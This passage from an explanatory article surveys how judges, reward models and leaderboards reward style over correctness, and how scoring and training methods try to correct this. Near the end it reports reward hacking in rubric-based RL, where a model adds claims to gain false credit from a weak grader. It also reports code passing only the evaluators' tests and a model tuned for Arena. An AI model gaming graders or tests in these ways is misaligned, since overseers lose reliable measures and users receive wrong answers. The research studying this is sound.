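A judge may be right to prefer a well-organized answer. Headings and lists can make a long technical explanation easier to follow and check, and in Soumik's test the preference for Markdown was generally stronger for technical questions than for creative writing. If the formatting helps people as much as the judges' verdicts imply, the preference should not be called a bias.

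One way to find out is to ask people about the same pairs, but that would require many more than two annotators, and preferably a test of how well they understand each version. Another is to score each quality separately. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the clarity score is meant to reflect presentation, so the objection applies to that score but not to the change in the feasibility score. The expert labels avoid the problem because they leave the text of the answers unchanged and so can't make it easier to read.

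When a question has a known answer, researchers can restyle only the wrong answer, which stays wrong however it is presented. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) did this with JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, math and code. A model rewrote each wrong answer in ten ways that exploit known weaknesses of judges, such as a preference for novelty. On the resulting JudgeBench-Pro benchmark, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, while Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of five judges, did so 20.4% of the time.

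Those error rates are much higher than a judge's would be in ordinary use, because Lai and colleagues kept only the rewrites that had fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, in both orders. In an earlier experiment without this filter, rewriting the wrong answers raised the error rates of seven small judges by an average of 6.9 percentage points. That figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had chosen the kinds of rewriting that increased errors on the same test.

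Length explains part of the effect. On a different set of questions, rewriting the answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers to the length of the originals lowered it to 27.9%. The cuts may also have removed some persuasive content, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from length alone.

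## Evaluations that separate presentation from correctness

The paired test isolates one marker by holding everything else fixed, but someone has to write the pairs. Public ranking sites instead collect votes on whatever the models write. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models, and the site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into ratings. A model can therefore climb the ranking by giving better answers or by giving longer, more neatly formatted ones.

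### Adjusting votes for style

Arena tries to subtract the effect of style. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's rating after the adjustment. The z terms describe how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give to that difference. Each z starts as

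z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

where f is the count for one answer. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. A regression then finds the ratings and weights that best fit the votes.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which gives log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If A's longer and more formatted answers contribute 0.5, the remainder is −0.095, so A would win only about 48% of votes if both models wrote in the same style. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.249 per standard deviation. At that weight, a lead of two standard deviations in length would contribute about 0.5 by itself.

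In the first adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting.

### When style and quality go together

The main objection to style control is that longer answers are often better. In the example, perhaps only 0.2 of the 0.5 came from a preference for length and formatting themselves, and the other 0.3 came from useful explanation that took more words. The fair win rate would then be 55%, and the adjustment would have removed credit for real quality. Giving each model its own rating allows for one model being both better and wordier than another overall. But if the same model's longer answers also tend to be more complete, the weight for length also captures the value of that completeness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that step-by-step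 reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares rubrics with preference votes on outputs that the researchers constructed to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but no regression could separate how often they recognized quality from how often they simply preferred the longer output. The researchers then regenerated the outputs so that the better one was shorter and asked the annotators to judge again, but they note that rewriting to a word count may itself change the quality.

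*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found similar evidence in a much larger set of votes. It analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When bold text was considered alone, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% once the regression included other formatting, and to 11% once it also included length and language. These features tend to appear together, so the votes cannot fully separate their effects.

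The language measures included vocabulary variety, calculated within a moving 50-word window to limit the effect of answer length. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 17% higher odds. It is hard to tell whether this reflects style or substance, since covering more topics also requires more different words. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. However, comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings together.

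*RSI Arena* had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then improve it using people's votes on the results. In the first round, people rated NVIDIA's own version of the model 21 points above the best agent-trained one, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. Style control reduced the gap to one point. In the second round, eight of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA's version even with style control. However, their benchmark scores barely changed, and changes in rating were unrelated to changes in benchmark score (a rank correlation of −0.19, though from only ten models).

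The assistant with the biggest gain had increased its median answer from 61 to 508 tokens. Much of that gain may be real, because 61 tokens is too few to answer many questions properly. It may also mean that a single weight for length does not fit so large a change. The weights were also unstable. The largest was for lists in the first round and for length in the second, with wide margins of error in both.

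Huang and colleagues note that style control has been the default view of Arena's main ranking since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes. The search ranking switched to unadjusted votes by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. A ranking of agents, added in June 2026, also uses signals from people's work sessions, such as whether they download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for loading time as well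 as length and formatting.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the high Arena ranking of one of them, Maverick. Testers soon noticed that the model behaved differently on other platforms. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which fell from second to fifth place with style control turned on. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, changed its policies and added the version that developers could download, which ranked below several older models.

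heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had included the word "experimental" in its entry's name. But readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the public model.

Style control lowered the experimental Maverick by three places, a small drop compared with the gap between the two versions, so length and formatting probably accounted for only part of what the customization had changed. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone to the adjustment, and the experimental Maverick was again among the models that lost rank. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. These adjustments correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, and a developer can tune a model for others.

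A developer can also enter many versions and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before the release. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only because of chance in the votes, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true rating, and style control would not correct that. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's other figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard.

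### Scoring that makes bluffing costly

Adjusting for style cannot make up for what voters don't know. Answers A and B about p = 0.03 have nearly the same length and formatting, so every z is close to zero. Votes will favor answer A only to the extent that voters know the definition.

A test with an answer key does not have this problem. But if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses nothing by bluffing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

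p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points for answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. With a penalty of k points, the threshold is k/(k + 1). Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem links guessing to rare facts, propose stating the threshold in the question so that a model knows how sure it needs to be.

The rule discourages wrong answers only when the model's internal probability of being right is low. The invented model from the table of p-values, standard terms and obscure trials would score better by declining the questions about obscure trials, where its chance of being right is 30% and its internal probability matches. On commonly misread statistics, its misconception comes with an internal probability of 95%, so the penalty gives it no reason to decline, even though it would lose an average of 2.6 points per question.

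The net scores in AA-Omniscience v1.1 and Anthropic's system card, both from 2026, subtract one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. *RSI Arena* also used AA-Omniscience as one of its tests. The size of the penalty can change which model ranks first. The table shows the AA-Omniscience results of two models, recalculated under three penalties.

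| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |

The last row is somewhat unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might have declined to answer more often if it had been tested with the higher penalty. No single penalty suits every purpose, because a wrong guess does very little harm in a brainstorming session, while a wrong dose can do a great deal.

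This kind of scoring suits short questions with one answer. A long report may contain fifty claims, and the grader would first have to separate them and check each one. The scoring also ignores hedges, so "possibly 1932" loses as many points as "1932" if the year is wrong.

### Judging the finished work

Many expert tasks have no answer key but do produce results. A research proposal shows its author's command of a field before anyone knows whether the idea works, so signs of expertise strongly influence its reviewers. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, language-processing researchers reviewed ideas without knowing who had written them and rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

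Their follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested the ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from one of the two sources, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

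The difference between the two falls in scores suggests that the model's proposals had looked better than they were. A general fall would prove little, since few experiments go as well as proposed. Some projects may have failed because of the person doing the work, but random assignment should spread those failures evenly. The model dates from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The method also took well over 4,000 hours of skilled work for 43 ideas.

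OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) evaluates only the finished document. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts from the same occupation then compared a model's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where experts rated just under half of its work as good as the professional's or better. It stood out for appearance, including formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

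So the model with the best-looking work came first, even with specialists as judges. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since presentation is part of this work, unlike defining a p-value. But a buyer can't tell from a single preference score whether a model's strength is accuracy or appearance. The graders' separate comments on each are more useful for that than their votes. No one filed the briefs or acted on the spreadsheets, so an error that the experts missed would stay hidden.

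### Final answers and tests

When a program grades a solution by comparing a number with the correct one, the quality of the writing doesn't affect the score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Most involve adapting a known method to a new case, such as moving a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four.

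Physicists usually give such results as formulas, and a correct formula can be written in many equivalent ways. An AI judge could decide whether two formulas match, but it would add errors of its own, so the team put numbers into the questions. One problem asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The revised version gives the axion's mass and speed and the properties of the material, so the answer is a number that is hard to guess.

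The researchers tested five agents, each a language model with tools for running programs, with and without web search.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems, for an average of under $3 each. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve and depended partly on wordplay in the question. Here the model's competence matches its expert style, as we can see from the results without relying on the prose.

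The weaker agents' mistakes show what the check can catch. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the right paper and used its formulas, but left them in their five-dimensional form. A solution like that cites a relevant source and uses the correct terms throughout, so a reader would have to follow the derivation to notice the mistake. Checking the final number reveals it immediately.

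The check also found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. The researchers had first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but those answers turned out to be right. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but never lower it, so in principle it favors the model. Still, a wrong method is very unlikely to produce the same long number as a correct one, so the matches are strong evidence that the model's answers are correct. However, some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which could give the key and the model the same mistake.

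Other tests also have errors in their answer keys, which can make a competent model appear fluent but incompetent. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found faulty evaluations, with the best models close to the maximum score.

A final answer tests understanding only if a misunderstanding would change it. Asking for the percentage that goes with p = 0.03 would not distinguish answer A from answer B, since both include 3%. A better question describes 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and asks what share of positive trial results come from drugs that don't work. The trials give a positive result, meaning a p-value below 0.05, for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. That makes 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so the answer is 45/125, or 36%. Someone who interprets p-values as in answer B would probably say 5%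 or less.

Tests for computer programs have the same weakness, because a program can pass them and still fail on a case they leave out. Wen and colleagues' tuned model learned to write programs that passed its evaluators' few simple tests but failed on other cases. Checking numerical answers also doesn't measure how well a model chooses a physics research question worth asking, or changes it when it proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents do this less well than they calculate.

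### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

In mathematics, evaluators can check a whole proof, which is stricter than checking only the final answer. In a proof language such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. Whether the proof passes depends on whether it has gaps, not on how elegant it is. This matters more as models produce proofs that few people could referee. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, for which OpenAI released a formal proof in September 2026.

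The program checks the proof of the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem that the author meant. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2:

- Intended: for every number N, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.
- Written: for every number N, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime.

The second version leaves out "greater than N", so the pair 3 and 5 proves it for every N, and the checker will accept that proof. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

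A statement's definitions or conditions can contain similar mistakes. If no object meets the conditions, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. A proof may also assume, as an extra axiom, most of what is hard to prove, so a reviewer needs to list the axioms as well as run the checker. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, but it still requires knowledge of the subject.

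The checker also doesn't verify the accompanying article. A model could attach a correct formal proof to an introduction that exaggerates the result or misdescribes earlier work, and the proof would make claims it does not support seem more credible, much as a real citation can.

### Indicators shown to users

People who ask a chatbot about their medicine have no proof or answer key to check the answer with. Developers can instead show a factuality indicator next to the answer, such as a confidence level or a list of sources. *When Should I Trust This?* compared several designs in an experiment with 5,151 American adults and found that confidence labels had a small effect.

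Each participant saw a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a houseplant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the design variations showed confidence as a "high" or "low" label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a figure of 85% or 30%. Other versions had icons for sources, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", and some had no indicator. The answer was either right or wrong, and one wrong version gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

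Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. The difference in ratings between high and low confidence labels was about as small. No indicator design produced significantly higher accuracy ratings than another, although people trusted a plain confidence label or source icons slightly more than a percentage. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the choice of indicator had no significant effect.

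The experiment paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the labels had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and could not have helped anyone. Its results therefore don't show that indicators are useless. The small effects suggest only that many people might not use a more informative label. The effects also faded once the correct answers were revealed, which is expected because a confidence label has little value after that. The exchanges were screenshots, so nobody could open a source and the icons served only as markers.

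Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest another difficulty, which is that people interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. One user thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer and she didn't need to, so an overconfident label would do her more harm than no label.

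The interviewees preferred designs that showed the passage a claim came from, so that readers didn't have to search a whole page for it. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers and 39 said they never did. Those who did check mostly looked elsewhere online or reviewed the sources provided. Asking the chatbot for its confidence level was among the least common methods.

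## Training methods that reward correctness instead of its signs

Few chatbot users always check the answers they get, so much depends on how developers train the model. In the formula from the section on preference tuning, r = a · substance + b · marker, developers can try to reduce b, the weight of the marker, or increase a, the weight of correctness. They can also replace the learned score with a reward for something they can check.

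### Pairs that differ in one respect

In the invented pool of 200 answers, the reward model learned a large weight for citations because, when only one answer in a pair had a citation, that answer was correct 16 times as often as it was wrong. Developers can weaken this link by writing counterfactual pairs, in which a marker and correctness no longer go together.

For every 100 original pairs, they might add 60 in which only the wrong answer has a citation. The counts are then 64 and 64, and the best-fitting b drops from 2.8 to 0. If they add 100 instead, the counts are 64 and 104, and b is about −0.5. A reward model that cannot check the claims then picks the answer without a citation 62% of the time, so it penalizes good citations too.

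In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used counterfactual pairs first to test reward models and then to retrain them. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the result without the exaggeration, so it had rewritten both versions in the pair. In an example about exercise, the plain version mentions "healthy blood pressure" and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

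Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers counted how often a reward model's choice differed from the majority's. They call this miscalibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. Four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness.

The likely source is the training data that all four reward models share. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The reward models had apparently turned a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference.

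To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and added it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

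After retraining, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Before retraining, the models had favored lists about as often as people did and agreement with the user somewhat less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Both increases are small for 100 pairs per feature, but they are consistent with overcorrection. Developers therefore need to measure people's preference for a feature before training against it. The test also measures how well the models match people's preferences, not correctness, so a retrained model could still reward a wrong answer that people like.

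### Changing the substance instead

A list of five features leaves out any other markers of expertise. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that doesn't need such a list. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers makes the reward model sensitive to substance.

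Crome uses a second set of pairs to teach the reward model to ignore everything except how well an answer addresses the question. It attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If two answers about p-values appear under a question about watering tomatoes, neither is useful, so a reward model that still prefers one must be responding to something else. Srivastava and colleagues report that average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in safety (13.2%) and reasoning (7.2%).

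Crome depends on the knowledge of the model that does the rewriting. If that model has learned the common misreading of p-values, it could turn answer A into answer B as a supposed improvement and train the reward model to prefer the mistake.

Another approach is to search for the markers that raise a particular reward model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two scored answers and suggest what earned the higher score. They test each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion counts as confirmed if the scores move as predicted both times. For one reward model, this confirmed 48% of the suggestions from their best explainer, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed, which is a good reason to test a plausible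 account of a reward model's behavior before accepting it. The team then writes the suspicious features into rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and reports less reward hacking after retraining.

Developers can also keep the comparisons they have and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how each comparison affects a reward model's benchmark performance and reweight the comparisons accordingly. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on the part of the RM-Bench test where style favors the wrong answer, while preserving its overall accuracy. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes bias directions from a finished reward model without retraining it, which raised accuracy on the same part by an average of 7.3 points across six models.

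Reweighting lowered accuracy on some of RM-Bench's safety questions. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. The weights worked without recalculation for smaller and larger models of the same family, and partly for a model from another family. Since the method selects weights by their effect on benchmarks, its gains on ordinary questions could be smaller.

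### A separate score for length

An older design leaves the training pairs alone and splits the reward in two. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict people's choices, and an extra penalty pushes length into the second output:

penalty = |correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length

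The penalty is lowest when r_Q has no correlation with length and r_L correlates perfectly with it. Another term keeps the two outputs from using the same direction in the model's internal state. After training the reward model, developers discard r_L and tune the language model on r_Q alone.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's tau) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
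| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation between the quality score and length disappeared, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. But the quality score still does worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, and the accuracies imply that the quality score picks it in about 73%. The score can still favor the longer answer in a pair without correlating with length overall, possibly because the correlation mixes answers to many different questions, while each pair answers the same question.

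Language models tuned on the quality score won more comparisons than ordinary models with responses of similar length, whether GPT-4 or eight college students judged them. Their knowledge hardly changed, and their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, stayed within about 0.1 points of the untuned model's 49.8%. Removing a sign of expertise from the reward stops training from reinforcing it, but it doesn't teach the model any facts.

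### Rewards for accurate confidence

Hedges and stated confidence need a different treatment, because the aim is to make them informative and not to remove them. One way is to have the model state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1 and to subtract the Brier penalty from its reward:

Brier penalty = (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it pays 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it states 100%, it pays nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. In general, with a true chance p of being right,

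average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if the stated confidence equals the true chance, so bluffing and false modesty both cost something.

A model trained on this penalty alone could cheat by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the penalty with a point for being right:

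reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

A model that states its true chance p of being right receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². The average is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

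Not every penalty for inaccurate confidence has this property. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

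Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares its results with those of the usual reward, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets in general knowledge, math and science.

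| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly, while accuracy fell by less than one point. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier penalty, the AUC was 0.69. On the other tasks, confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, a large error for someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a new subject.

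In a second experiment, on math problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with a reward for correctness alone. The researchers also tried using 500 worked examples to teach the model to analyze its uncertainty before this training. That version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably.

The method can in principle correct a confident misconception. On the commonly misread statistics in the earlier invented table, the model's internal probability was 95%, but it was right 10% of the time. Its average penalty per question would be 0.81 if it stated 95% and 0.09 if it stated 10%. Because an answer key, not the model's own probability, determines whether an answer counts as correct, training pushes the model to state low confidence even in a wrong answer it gives every time. This only works if the training questions include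 the misconception or something like it, and the answer key is right.

These experiments used short answers followed by a number, so they do not show that hedges in ordinary prose would improve. In a long answer, developers would have to check and score each claim separately, as with penalties for wrong answers in tests. They would also need to turn "may" or "probably" into a number, but Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge can express different levels of confidence in different subjects. A model could also correctly state 60% confidence at the end of an answer and still open with an unhedged claim such as "It means".

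### Where a program can check the answer

Damani and colleagues could calculate both parts of the reward because each question had a known answer. When a program compares answers with a key or runs tests on code, style does not affect the reward, so there is no b to reduce.

The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation, so a lucky guess gets as much reward as a sound derivation. Wrong answers aren't penalized, so a model loses nothing by bluffing, which probably explains why the usual reward worsened calibration on the other tasks. The program that checks answers can also be too strict. In the first experiment, it required an exact match, so it could reject a right answer that was worded differently. Training can still make a habit more common if the habit tends to occur with right answers, as Soubki and colleagues showed with suggested answers.

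For most questions people ask a doctor or a lawyer, no program exists that can check whether an answer is correct. A good reply to a worried parent has to be accurate, cover the important points, leave out what doesn't matter and make clear whether to go to a hospital. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common. Developers can check parts of a reply, such as a dose, but a reply with the correct dose is still a bad one if it misses an emergency.

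### How a rubric becomes a reward

For open-ended questions like these, developers often reward a model by rubric. An AI judge, here called the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

reward = (Σ⁺ w · g + Σ⁻ |w| · (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what the answer should do, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe what it should avoid. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

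A rubric for the doctor's question about p = 0.03 could give 5 points for the right definition, 2 for mentioning the effect size, 2 for the confidence interval and 1 for citing professional guidance. A stricter version would also subtract 5 points for calling p the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

| Answer | First rubric | Stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.33 |
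| The right definition and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Under the first rubric, answer B earns as much as an answer that gives only the right definition, because B's sensible advice and citation make up for its error. The stricter rubric gives the two different scores. Both rubrics depend on the grader. A grader that looks only for a mention of the null hypothesis would accept answer B's definition, and the first rubric would then give answer B full marks.

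### When the grader gives credit wrongly

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, graded the same answers. On the medical questions, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts and the strong one on 92%.

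Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and grader | At the first check | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
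| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the panel agreed were not there. The true share may be higher, because a credit did not count as wrong if even one panel member dissented. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed almost the same pattern.

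The graders gave credit wrongly in three ways, each about equally common. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, a criterion asked for several things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the specific claim, which is how answer B's definition could pass. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

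An outside test confirmed that the model was getting worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though the grader's own scores kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt. As the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities converge. In all four runs, the gap between them tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

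### When the rubric itself leaves things out

A strong grader did not solve the whole problem. The researchers asked the three panel models to compare the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. When given the rubric, the panel models chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the untrained version on 78.4%.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

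The rubrics' weights may explain why completeness and correctness moved in opposite directions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require the grader to verify a claim or that forbid something had only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what an answer about a fever should mention than everything false or irrelevant it might add. During training, the share of criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

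A model trained this way can raise its score by adding claims, since each one may match a criterion and a false one seldom lowers the score. An answer with 10 claims and a 5% error rate has half an error on average. If the model expands it to 40 claims and 10% are wrong, it has four errors, but it also covers far more of the checklist. The trained model's answers did become longer, with more claims in total and more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with different weights, which would have tested the explanation directly.

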